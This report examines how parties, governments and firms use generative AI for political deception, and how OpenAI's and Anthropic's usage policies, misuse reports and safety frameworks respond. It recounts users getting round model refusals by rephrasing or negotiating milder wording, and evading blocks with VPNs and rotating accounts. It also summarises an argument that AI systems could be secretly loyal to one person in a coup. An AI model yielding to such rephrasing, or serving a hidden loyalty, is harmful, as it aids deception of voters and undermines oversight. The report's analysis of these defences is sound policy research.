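Platforms can also stop selling political ads. Since 10 October 2025, a European Union regulation has required political ads to disclose who paid for them and how much. It also restricts the use of personal data to target them, and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's annual turnover. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU before the rules applied, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would stop too. Both complained that the rules were unclear and hard to apply.

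Withdrawing from political advertising stops deceptive ads without anyone having to decide which ones are deceptive, but it also stops honest ads and does not affect free posts. The Magyar video appeared less than a month after the regulation took effect, and EFCSN describes AI-generated images and videos as "omnipresent" on Facebook during that campaign. A governing party with a large following can manage without ads more easily than a newcomer who has to pay to reach people.

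Withdrawal also makes political messages harder to trace. Meta's public ad library shows that the AI ads by Citizens for Sanity against Talarico had appeared on Facebook about 1.4 million times by 22 June 2026. No equivalent record shows who paid for an influencer's ordinary post. Meta forbids parties and candidates to use paid partnerships with creators, but it can enforce this only if it learns about the payment. Megafon took in about $19 million in 2025, and the exact source of the money is unknown. In a 2023 interview, Szakács said it was "a secret" how he earned money from social media.

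## How AI companies' usage policies treat institutional customers

The company whose AI helps make a deceptive post may see it being made, whereas a platform sees it only once someone uploads it. AI companies set *usage policies*, rules on what customers may do with their models, and can cut off customers who break them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both put new versions into effect in November 2026. Both companies ban deception and can make exceptions for governments, but their rules on honest campaigning differ.

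### Banning campaigns or banning deception

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". They also forbid political campaigning and lobbying, honest or not. A help page, OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines campaigning as making or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may ask ChatGPT to draft a speech for a person to deliver, or to summarise polling for its staff. It may not use OpenAI's models to produce campaign emails, texts or posts in bulk, or to run a public chatbot. Messages tailored to groups of voters break the rule even if a person checks them before they are sent.

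Anthropic had a broad ban in 2024 too. It did not let candidates build chatbots that pretended to be them, or let anyone use Claude for targeted political campaigns. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) relaxed the ban from 15 September 2025, because users had said it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The new policy prohibited political uses only if they were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or targeted voters.

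The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The policy has no separate rule on targeting voters, although its privacy and surveillance rules would cover some profiling. It describes deception in much more detail than OpenAI's does. The banned practices include inventing people or news outlets, hiding who sponsored a message, and misleading people about "how widely a view is held", as a false crowd does.

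| | OpenAI, from 20 November 2026 | Anthropic, from 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Bans deceit in general, with examples such as fake voter letters | Bans fake people, fake outlets, fake reviews and hidden sponsorship |
| Honest campaign messages | Bans them at scale | Allows them |
| Campaign chatbots | Bans public ones | Apparently allows them if they disclose that they are AI |
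| A real person's likeness | Requires consent if the result could confuse people about what is authentic | Bans misleading impersonation but allows clearly disclosed parody |
| Influence work for a state | Bans deceit but can grant exceptions | Bans deceptive campaigns but can tailor government contracts |
| Main change since 2024 | Set out approval rules for security agencies and resellers (2026) | Dropped its general ban on campaigning (2025) |

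The chatbot that texted Wisconsin voters in 2026 introduced itself as a virtual assistant. A campaign could probably run such a bot on Claude, but not on OpenAI's models, even if the bot deceived no one. OpenAI's rules would very probably also exclude the Talarico video, both because it is campaign material against a candidate and because it uses his likeness without consent. Anthropic's rules are more open to dispute. They ban content that falsely appears to come from a candidate, including synthetic media "not disclosed as synthetic". The NRSC could argue that its faint label counts as disclosure, though the invented asides would still be a problem. In practice, Anthropic's rule would have applied only to the script, because Claude could not generate images as of September 2026.

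OpenAI's approach is easier to apply, because its staff don't have to decide whether a campaign email is honest. But it takes the tool away from honest campaigns, and some will use another company's model. Anthropic's approach is fairer to those campaigns but depends on facts the company often can't see, such as whether a finished article names its sponsor.

In Anthropic's own tests of 300 harmful election requests paired with 300 legitimate ones, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 per cent of the time. This suggests the models can recognise plainly harmful requests. But a consultant can ask for fifty letters without revealing that they will be sent under strangers' names.

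### Exceptions for governments

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for ordinary customers depend on what the customer does. OpenAI applies its campaign limits to everyone, not only official campaigns, and Anthropic doesn't exclude any industry as such. For governments, the rules also depend on who the customer is.

OpenAI requires customers to get its approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence use. It can then exempt a particular agency from some rules for a particular purpose. OpenAI says in its principles for these partnerships that it expects to work with the United States and its allies, but that being an ally is not enough. It also considers whether a government is democratic, respects human rights and has real oversight.

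OpenAI's principles exclude mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without proper human judgement, and uses that evade the law or oversight. They don't mention covert influence operations abroad, and they say they don't categorically rule out intelligence or offensive military operations. US Special Operations Command's plan for AI agents that argue with foreign critics would need an exception from the ban on deceit, but the principles don't clearly prevent OpenAI from granting one.

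The principles are stricter about a government's own population. They reject domestic uses of AI to "fabricate, manipulate, or falsely substantiate evidence". That would cover a doctored photograph that prosecutors showed to a jury. It less clearly covers one that a press office posted online, like the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, though the general ban on deceit might cover it.

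Anthropic's policy lets the company adapt its restrictions by contract to the mission and legal powers of "certain governmental customers", if it judges the safeguards adequate. In an earlier explanation of these exceptions, Anthropic gave the example of letting selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence, and said that the ban on disinformation campaigns would remain. The current policy doesn't list that ban, or any other restriction, as one that such a contract must keep. A reader of the policy therefore can't rule out that Anthropic has permitted a disinformation campaign, though the omission isn't evidence that it has.

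OpenAI compares its future decisions on government uses to "case law", in which each decision guides later ones. The comparison fails for outsiders because courts publish their case law, whereas OpenAI commits only to sharing its precedents within the company. Citizens can read which uses OpenAI won't support in principle, but not which agencies have exceptions or for what purposes.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

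A supplier also has to get a government to accept its limits. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the talks collapsed. President Trump then ordered the government to phase out the company's tools within six months, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security on 27 February. That label can affect a company's business with both the department and other federal contractors.

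OpenAI took over the work. On 2 March it added language to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Under the new terms, the department won't use OpenAI's tools for domestic surveillance of Americans, and military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The Intercept pointed out that month that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, so outsiders couldn't check how the terms fit together.

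The dispute shows that an AI company can refuse a government's terms, but it can suffer for doing so, and the government may still buy similar technology elsewhere. A supplier can also win some concessions, since the department accepted OpenAI's wording on surveillance days after falling out with Anthropic. But that wording begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so it may add less to existing law than Anthropic's proposed ban would have.

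Neither company's public dispute was about deceptive content, so nobody knows whether either would risk a contract over it. A promise to stay within the law would do little to protect foreign audiences, because American law allows the military to run some covert influence operations abroad.

### From refusals to public reports

The model can refuse a request. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) adds that the same user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations. Those requests gave OpenAI evidence of a much larger effort.

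A refusal may only lead the user to rephrase. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic who wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In another case, the builder of a system for manipulating Malaysian elections negotiated milder wording after several refusals and carried on.

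OpenAI sometimes changes the output rather than refusing a request. Since October 2026, it has responded to requests for pictures of election interference with cartoonish illustrations instead of realistic images, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

**Account checks** are fairly easy to evade. OpenAI blocks access from China, and Anthropic's services are blocked in Iran, but users in both countries gained access through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Charging money may work better. ElevenLabs' dollar-a-month fee, which tied users to payment accounts, seemed to reduce misuse in India. Daepp and colleagues based this on fact-checkers' impressions rather than a count.

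Identity checks deter people who are afraid of being traced, but a party committee or an advertising agency may not mind the AI company knowing its name. To catch deception by such a customer, the company would also have to ask who the content is for and where it will appear. Anthropic has verification programmes for security and biology researchers who want looser safeguards, but its policy mentions nothing similar for firms that write political messages for others. OpenAI once required developers to register their applications, but replaced this requirement with monitoring in November 2022.

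AI companies detect misuse through both automated systems and human investigation. Anthropic's September report covers nine influence operations, of which the company found seven itself and two through tips. One tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and the other from OpenAI, which had noticed users in Kenya returning to its platform.

A ban stops a customer from using one company's models, but the customer can still switch to another's. *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, an item from The Verge, describes how OpenAI cut off Delphi, the start-up that built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips in 2024. Delphi built it for a super PAC, an outside group that can raise unlimited money. According to the item, the super PAC planned to try again with an open-source model.

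Public reports also damage the operator's reputation, which should worry an established business more than an anonymous troll. Anthropic named LKM Company, a French advertising agency, as the operator of about 70 fake news sites that published at least 8,913 articles. It also traced the Malaysian system to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. Outsiders cannot verify much of this because Anthropic holds the conversations that support its conclusions.

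### Who appears in the reports

The published cases involve rival states more often than political parties or friendly governments. The table covers all nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report and a selection of other cases from 2025 and 2026. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes one of the cases, a network of more than 100 social media bots that pushed clients' political views.

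| Client or operator | Anthropic's cases | OpenAI's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rival state, or people probably working for one | Russian operation in the Central African Republic; Russian state media; Iranian propaganda bodies | "Nine-emdash Line", "Cyber Special Operations", "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs", all linked to China |
| Government friendly to the United States | Officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | |
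| Commercial operator with unconfirmed clients | LKM Company; BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri; the 2025 bot network | Comm&Sense in the Philippines |
| Domestic political operator | Pro-government posts in Kenya; fake news for the Awami League in Bangladesh | |
| Exiled opposition | People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran | |

Only three of the nine cases in Anthropic's September report involve rival states, but none involves a party or ministry in the United States or Europe. Anthropic found no proof that the party in the Bangladeshi case had directed or paid for the work. OpenAI's selected cases focus more on China, although its 2024 report exposed STOIC, an Israeli firm that reportedly worked for an Israeli ministry.

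The UAE case shows that Anthropic will sometimes accuse a friendly government. It linked the operation to Emirati officials with high confidence. The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and wrote testimony about Sudan that didn't mention the UAE, for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic's overview says that someone delivered ghost-written testimony there, but its case study says the company can't confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

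Some of the imbalance may be real, since Russia, China and Iran run many covert operations. But the companies are also more likely to find and publish these cases. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes disrupting "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" as part of the company's mission. A team with that task will naturally spend more time on Chinese accounts than on American consultancies. Users in blocked countries also break the rules just by logging in, and outside groups that track Russian propaganda send the companies tips about it.

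An American agency with an approved exception would be much less likely to appear in a threat report. Work that OpenAI has authorised isn't misuse under its policy, and OpenAI acknowledges in its principles that it may have a limited view of sensitive government settings. The companies may also hesitate to accuse large customers or the government that regulates them, though there is no direct evidence of this and the UAE case is some evidence against it.

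The number of published cases can't show whether American and European institutions misuse the models less or just attract less scrutiny. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Outsiders could tell the difference if the companies also published how many accounts they investigated in each country and how many they cleared.

### What suppliers can't see

A company can't monitor how people use a model they have downloaded. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether small models on ordinary hardware could stay in character as political commentators. Four models, including Google's Gemma, played eight characters in 180 online discussions and produced 11,520 replies. Olejnik concluded that even small organisations could now fully automate this work. Another AI model judged the replies, with no human ratings, and the study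 didn't measure persuasion, so it is better evidence that an agency could produce such posts than that anyone would believe them.

Olejnik also wrote that no confirmed state actor had yet run a significant operation on a hosted model, probably because a covert operator can't trust a supplier that might expose it. Anthropic's 2026 cases show that several state-linked operators took that risk anyway, probably because hosted models were better or more convenient, or because they didn't expect to get caught. Exposure may push the more careful operators towards local models, which OpenAI says China's strategy already emphasises. If so, the public reports would mostly describe careless operators.

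Resellers create another gap, because a company that offers access to someone else's model may know its customers when the model's maker does not. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, and since 20 November OpenAI has required approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. An application doesn't need this approval just because it uses OpenAI's models for some features, so a tool that writes social media posts for campaigns might not need it.

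Agencies can hide their clients even when they use their own names. LKM's network rewrote the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. It published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, mostly favourable to the country's government, but Anthropic couldn't confirm who had commissioned them. The ban removed the agency's access, but any client could still hire another agency.

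The requests often look like ordinary marketing. The user behind the Kenyan operation asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets, many of which praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The user had promoted shops with the same template. Asking for posts that looked like spontaneous public comment revealed the deception, but a more discreet user could ask for 50 short posts in different styles and later publish them from 50 accounts.

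Edited photographs raise the same problem. If Google's tool correctly identified OpenAI's software as involved in Trump's picture of a restored White House column, someone may simply have asked for a cleaner column. OpenAI's systems may have had no information about the column's real condition or the words posted with the picture, and therefore little reason to refuse.

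## What institutional users change in misuse threat models

An AI company can't investigate every request to write fifty short posts or tidy up a column, so it has to decide which users to worry about. It usually does this with a *threat model*, a structured account of who might cause harm, how, to whom, and what would stop them.

Suppose the company wants to model a troll network paid to smear candidates. The *actor* is a small team that hides its identity, and its *motive* is money. It gets *access* through accounts opened under false names. AI gives it the *capability* to write fluently in a foreign language, and fake social media profiles give it *reach*. The main *deterrent* is the risk of losing all those accounts at once. Each part suggests a safeguard. Identity checks make access harder, refusals limit capability, and platforms can cut reach by removing profiles.

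Most of these safeguards work because the network has to hide, but a political party or government ministry usually doesn't. It can open an account in its own name, pay the bill and make the same requests as honest customers.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) divides an AI-written campaign into four stages at which someone could stop it. Propagandists need a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that believes it. A national party can buy the model and the access, and it already has a way to distribute the text. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the audience will believe the text, and the party's name may make that more likely.

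### What 191 reported cases looked like

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), from Google, is the best-known attempt to base misuse threat models on real incidents. It collects 191 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers used a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, then searched for more cases by keyword. Their definition of misuse covers deliberate harmful use by organisations as well as individuals, so it doesn't exclude lawful institutions.

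Nearly nine in ten cases involved people using an AI system's ordinary abilities rather than attacking the system. Outside research and testing, the team found only two attacks on AI systems. Most of the misuse required very little technical skill. A threat model built around skilled hackers would therefore have missed most of this misuse, including nearly everything a campaign's press office might do.

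Influencing public opinion was the most common goal, at 27 per cent. That figure is based on 249 tactics, and one case could involve several, so it only approximates the share of cases. The team classified political images from both party staff and state-sponsored operations as "disinformation".

The study also describes uses that blur the line between authenticity and deception but aren't openly malicious and don't clearly break the AI tools' terms of service. Consultants for Philadelphia's sheriff invented favourable news stories for her campaign website. In Argentina, a presidential candidate's staff used AI images that showed him as a soldier in battle. Two activist groups recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to press Congress to act on guns.

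This group fits institutional users better than anything else in the study, but its cases differ widely in how likely they are to deceive. The sheriff's stories could easily mislead a voter, while few Argentines would have thought the candidate had been photographed at war. Whether a use breaks the terms also depends on which version of the terms applies. Invented news stories would probably break OpenAI's current ban on deceit.

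Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that media reports favour sensational incidents and miss covert ones. For institutions, their sample therefore probably overcounts deepfakes of political candidates and undercounts forged letters to regulators. It also ends before convincing AI video became cheap. They suggest a system for sharing anonymised reports, similar to one used in aviation. That would improve the counts, but anonymity would remove publicity, which is one of the few things that restrain an institution.

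### The marketing firms

In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues predicted that propagandists could get around restrictions on access to language models by hiring marketing firms. AI companies would probably give these firms access because the firms also have legitimate uses for the models. OpenAI was one of three organisations behind the study, so it knew about the problem early.

Later cases support the prediction about access. Three businesses, STOIC in Israel, Comm&Sense in the Philippines and LKM Company in France, used commercial models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they didn't need to steal or build one.

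It is less clear how long such firms keep their access, because the public knows only about the ones that were caught. OpenAI and Anthropic banned these three after discovering what they were doing, which suggests that access is easier to get than to keep. But a firm that has written fake comments undetected for three years would still have its account and wouldn't appear in any report.

The prediction also treats the firm as a front for a "bad actor", but the people involved may not see themselves that way. The consultant behind the 20,000 emails about gas heaters in Southern California took credit for the campaign in a trade magazine.

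Goldstein and colleagues had also anticipated that sort of campaign. They describe a Harvard medical student who answered Idaho's 2019 consultation on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, with comments written by GPT-2, an early language model. Volunteers couldn't tell these comments from human ones. One possible safeguard the study lists is for bodies that rely on public input to reduce their exposure to misleading AI content. The air-quality district in California was still checking comments by contacting their supposed senders, few of whom replied.

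### A troll network and a party committee

| Part of the threat model | Anonymous troll network | Party committee |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Hidden, so investigators must work out who runs it | Named, with staff, donors and lawyers |
| Motive | Money, disruption or a client's cause | Winning an election |
| Access | False names and rotating accounts | Ordinary paid accounts, or a contractor's |
| Capability | AI supplies fluent writing and labour it lacked | AI makes work it could already buy faster and cheaper |
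| Reach | Has to build or fake an audience | Has followers and can buy advertising |
| Deterrent | Losing its accounts | Losing votes, lawsuits and bad publicity |

The difference in motive makes requests harder to screen. Wanting to win an election is legal and normal, so knowing the committee's purpose barely helps an AI company judge whether a particular video will deceive people. The company has to look at the video and at how the committee will present it.

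Many threat models measure how much a tool helps someone do what they couldn't do before. That added capability matters less for institutional users than for a troll network. A campaign committee with a video budget could already attack an opponent in many ways, though rarely with a lifelike fake of that opponent.

The deterrents also affect what AI is worth to each of them. Goldstein and colleagues give a simple condition for AI-written posts to cost less than human ones, assuming that the model itself costs almost nothing to run:

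posts a person can review in an hour ÷ posts a person can write in an hour > 1 ÷ share of AI posts that are usable

When one AI-written post in five is usable, AI saves work only if a reviewer can check more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. A troll farm might manage that easily. But if a political party's lawyers would approve only one post in twenty, the reviewer would have to check more than twenty in that time, and would probably read each one more slowly. AI text therefore saves less work for a party that fears embarrassment. If the party stops worrying about its reputation, it can approve more posts with less checking, so weak penalties for deception also reduce the work it takes.

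### An illustrative calculation

Every number in this example is invented. A troll network and a party committee each publish one fake video. The number of people each video misleads is its audience multiplied by the share who believe it. The belief rate starts the same for both so that the difference in reach is easy to see.

| Invented figures | Troll network | Party committee |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |
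| Share who believe the fake | 10% | 10% |
| **People misled without safeguards** | **50,000** | **500,000** |
| Audience after account bans | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |
| **People misled after bans** | **5,000** | **500,000** |
| Share who believe it under a labelling rule | 10% | 7% |
| **People misled after bans and labels** | **5,000** | **350,000** |

The bans remove nine-tenths of the network's audience but don't affect the committee, which posts from its own account and can buy its software from another company. The committee obeys the labelling rule, but the network ignores it.

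In this example, labels prevent 150,000 false beliefs and bans prevent 45,000. A label that lowered the committee's belief rate by 0.9 percentage points would prevent as many false beliefs as the bans. Small improvements in how a large institution behaves can therefore prevent more false beliefs than nearly destroying a small network.

The number of people misled depends heavily on the belief rate, and nobody has measured how much an official name raises it. If the committee's name raised the rate to 15 per cent, and a label still cut it by three-tenths, the labelled video would mislead 525,000 people, more than the unlabelled video did at the original rate.

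A 30% reduction may be optimistic, because fake confessions often still swayed people who had seen a clear warning. The calculation also treats all false beliefs as equally harmful. A troll network that sends a few thousand voters to the wrong polling place could do more damage than a party that misleads half a million people into thinking an opponent is smug.

### Matching the safeguard to the actor

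The cases in earlier sections suggest a different priority for each kind of institutional user. Labels won't work for all of them, because a label doesn't help when a letter's supposed author never sent it, and a secret operation won't label its content.

| User | Safeguard likely to matter most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous troll network | Removal of accounts by platforms and AI companies | It can open new ones |
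| Party or campaign group | A label viewers will notice, with a penalty larger than the cost of labelling | Quotations can still mislead under a label |
| Ministry or leader's office | Independent photographs, witnesses and auditors | Sometimes only officials were present |
| Armed forces or intelligence agency | Approval from people outside the agency before use | Secrecy hides any failure to ask |
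| Public relations or advocacy firm | Named clients, and checks with supposed senders | Few people answer the checks |
| University | Consent rules and an ethics committee with binding powers | Some experiments need concealment |

Most of these safeguards are legal or social. Daepp and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and recommend that security researchers distinguish hostile deepfakes from promotional and obvious uses, and strengthen the social pressures that already restrain domestic political actors. This is good advice, but the 2026 American campaign showed that those pressures can weaken quickly.

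An AI company can still refuse to fabricate statements by real people, or ask an agency to name its client. But vetting customers more carefully would help less here than against other dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "trust-based access" among its possible safeguards, which means giving a dangerous capability only to users who won't cause severe harm with it. That makes sense for biology, where a known laboratory is much less likely than a stranger to build a weapon. It would work badly for deception, because a ministry can pass any identity check and still post an altered photograph.

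### Persuasion in the companies' safety frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is one of several safety frameworks in which AI companies set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The original version, published in December 2023, had four risk categories: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories in April 2025.

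OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet all five criteria, without saying which it failed, and argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need solutions across society. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, its limits on campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

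The decision is defensible by those criteria. The Talarico video caused no deaths. The gas-heater emails come closest to meeting the severity criterion, because the air district expected the rejected rules to save lives, but nobody knows whether the emails decided the vote. Faked public comments also predate generative AI, and the board could vote again. The criteria are designed for catastrophes, so they give little weight to many small deceptions that gradually make official pictures harder to trust.

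The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion had disappeared even from OpenAI's list of risks for further research. He considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the original framework's strengths. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

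Regulation has since led OpenAI to address the subject again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has defined no risk levels. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

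Monitoring is a sensible defense against false crowds, because a test before release can't show whether someone will later post fifty harmless comments under fifty false names. It is less effective against an institution whose requests look normal or whose use OpenAI has already approved.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations as people interact with it, and if severe harm could reasonably follow. The company still calls the threshold exploratory. It could apply to a chatbot that changes voters' minds, but it hardly fits a deepfake advertisement or an altered arrest photograph, because the people who see those never interact with the model.

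Google DeepMind doesn't recommend costly extra security for a model that reaches this threshold, because it thinks manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. That is reasonable if the manipulator is a troll network, but if it is a government, some of the defenders, such as prosecutors, election officials and public broadcasters, may answer to that government.

The framework attributes misuse to "threat actors", and its short passage on insider misuse seems to concern Google's own staff, since the controls it mentions are background checks and access restrictions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, also criticises the company for not saying who can block a model's release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Those omissions would matter more if a government customer were pressing for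 access.

Having a threshold doesn't mean that a company's models refuse harmful requests. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. These requests were far more extreme than those a normal political party would make, so a model that refused them all might still write a misleading attack ad.

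Other bodies still include manipulation among the risks they cover. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers influence and manipulation under malicious use. It concludes that AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, but that its real-world use for manipulation, though documented, is not yet widespread. Readers who rely on the "malicious use" heading may not consider cases that fit it poorly, such as a city that clones its mayor's voice to advertise jobs.

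### Insiders who want to seize power

The extreme case of institutional misuse is a leader who uses AI to take or keep power illegally. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove an old obstacle to coups, the need for cooperation from soldiers and officials who may refuse. They worry about AI systems loyal to one person, perhaps secretly, and about a small group having sole access to the most powerful systems.

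People who might use AI to stage a coup, like a press office that misleads the public, already have legitimate access to it, so checking who they are doesn't help. But a coup would require far more capable AI, and far more control over it, than a deceptive video does. Posting fake pictures doesn't show that a government intends to abolish elections.

### Who should judge lawful speakers

If ordinary threat models overlook parties and ministries, the obvious remedy is to add them as possible actors. The best argument for this is that investigators mostly find what they look for. Including an institution in a threat model doesn't accuse it of anything, just as a bank that plans for employee theft doesn't think most of its employees are thieves.

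Having AI companies judge governments and parties is dangerous because nobody elected the companies, and they sell to some of the institutions they would judge. They are also open to pressure, as Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department showed. Even a fair rule could look partisan. Republican sponsors paid for most of the AI ads counted in 2026, so a ban on all unlabelled synthetic ads would probably have affected mostly Republican ads. A rule against campaign chatbots can also hurt a challenger more than a president, whose government can negotiate an exception. Companies could reduce the danger by publishing their tests, giving reasons and allowing appeals, but winning an appeal after election day would not undo the harm to a campaign.

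Others would regulate the deceptive act, no matter who commits it. A rule against making a real person appear to say invented words would apply to a troll, a senator and a ministry, and nobody would have to decide which institutions were dangerous. It could also cover deception without AI, such as the Progress 2028 website, which pretended to come from Kamala Harris's side. South Australia's forty-year-old law against misleading political advertising shows that a similar law can last.

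The same act can be harmless or serious depending on who does it and to whom. O2's fake grandmother and a police department's fake protester both deceive the person they talk to, but few people would want the same penalty for both. Exceptions can solve that problem, but governments write the exceptions and are likely to exempt themselves. European countries can already exempt their own public bodies from fines for breaking labelling rules. In the United States, a broad ban on deceptive political speech would probably fail in court, as California's did.

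The remaining position is that voters and courts, rather than AI companies, should judge lawful speakers. This position is strong in a democracy, where exaggeration is part of politics and wrongly silencing a party may be worse than a misleading ad. People can answer or mock an openly sponsored video and hold it against its sponsor. Courts at least hear both sides and give public reasons, which AI companies seldom do.

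This works only if people know who deceived them and can do something about it. Readers of a Pentagon-funded news site in Latin America can't vote in American elections, and the people who breathe Southern California's air didn't vote on the gas-heater rules. Even when voters find out, they may not punish the party, as the experiment on party favourability suggested. Courts are often too slow to help before an election, and they can't punish what the law permits.

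These positions are partly about different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Looking harder at institutions helps investigators decide where to search, but punishment should depend on what an institution did. Voters are the best judges of an openly sponsored caricature, but they can't judge a fake crowd or a hidden sponsor until somebody exposes it. AI companies and regulators therefore have the strongest reason to act first in those cases.
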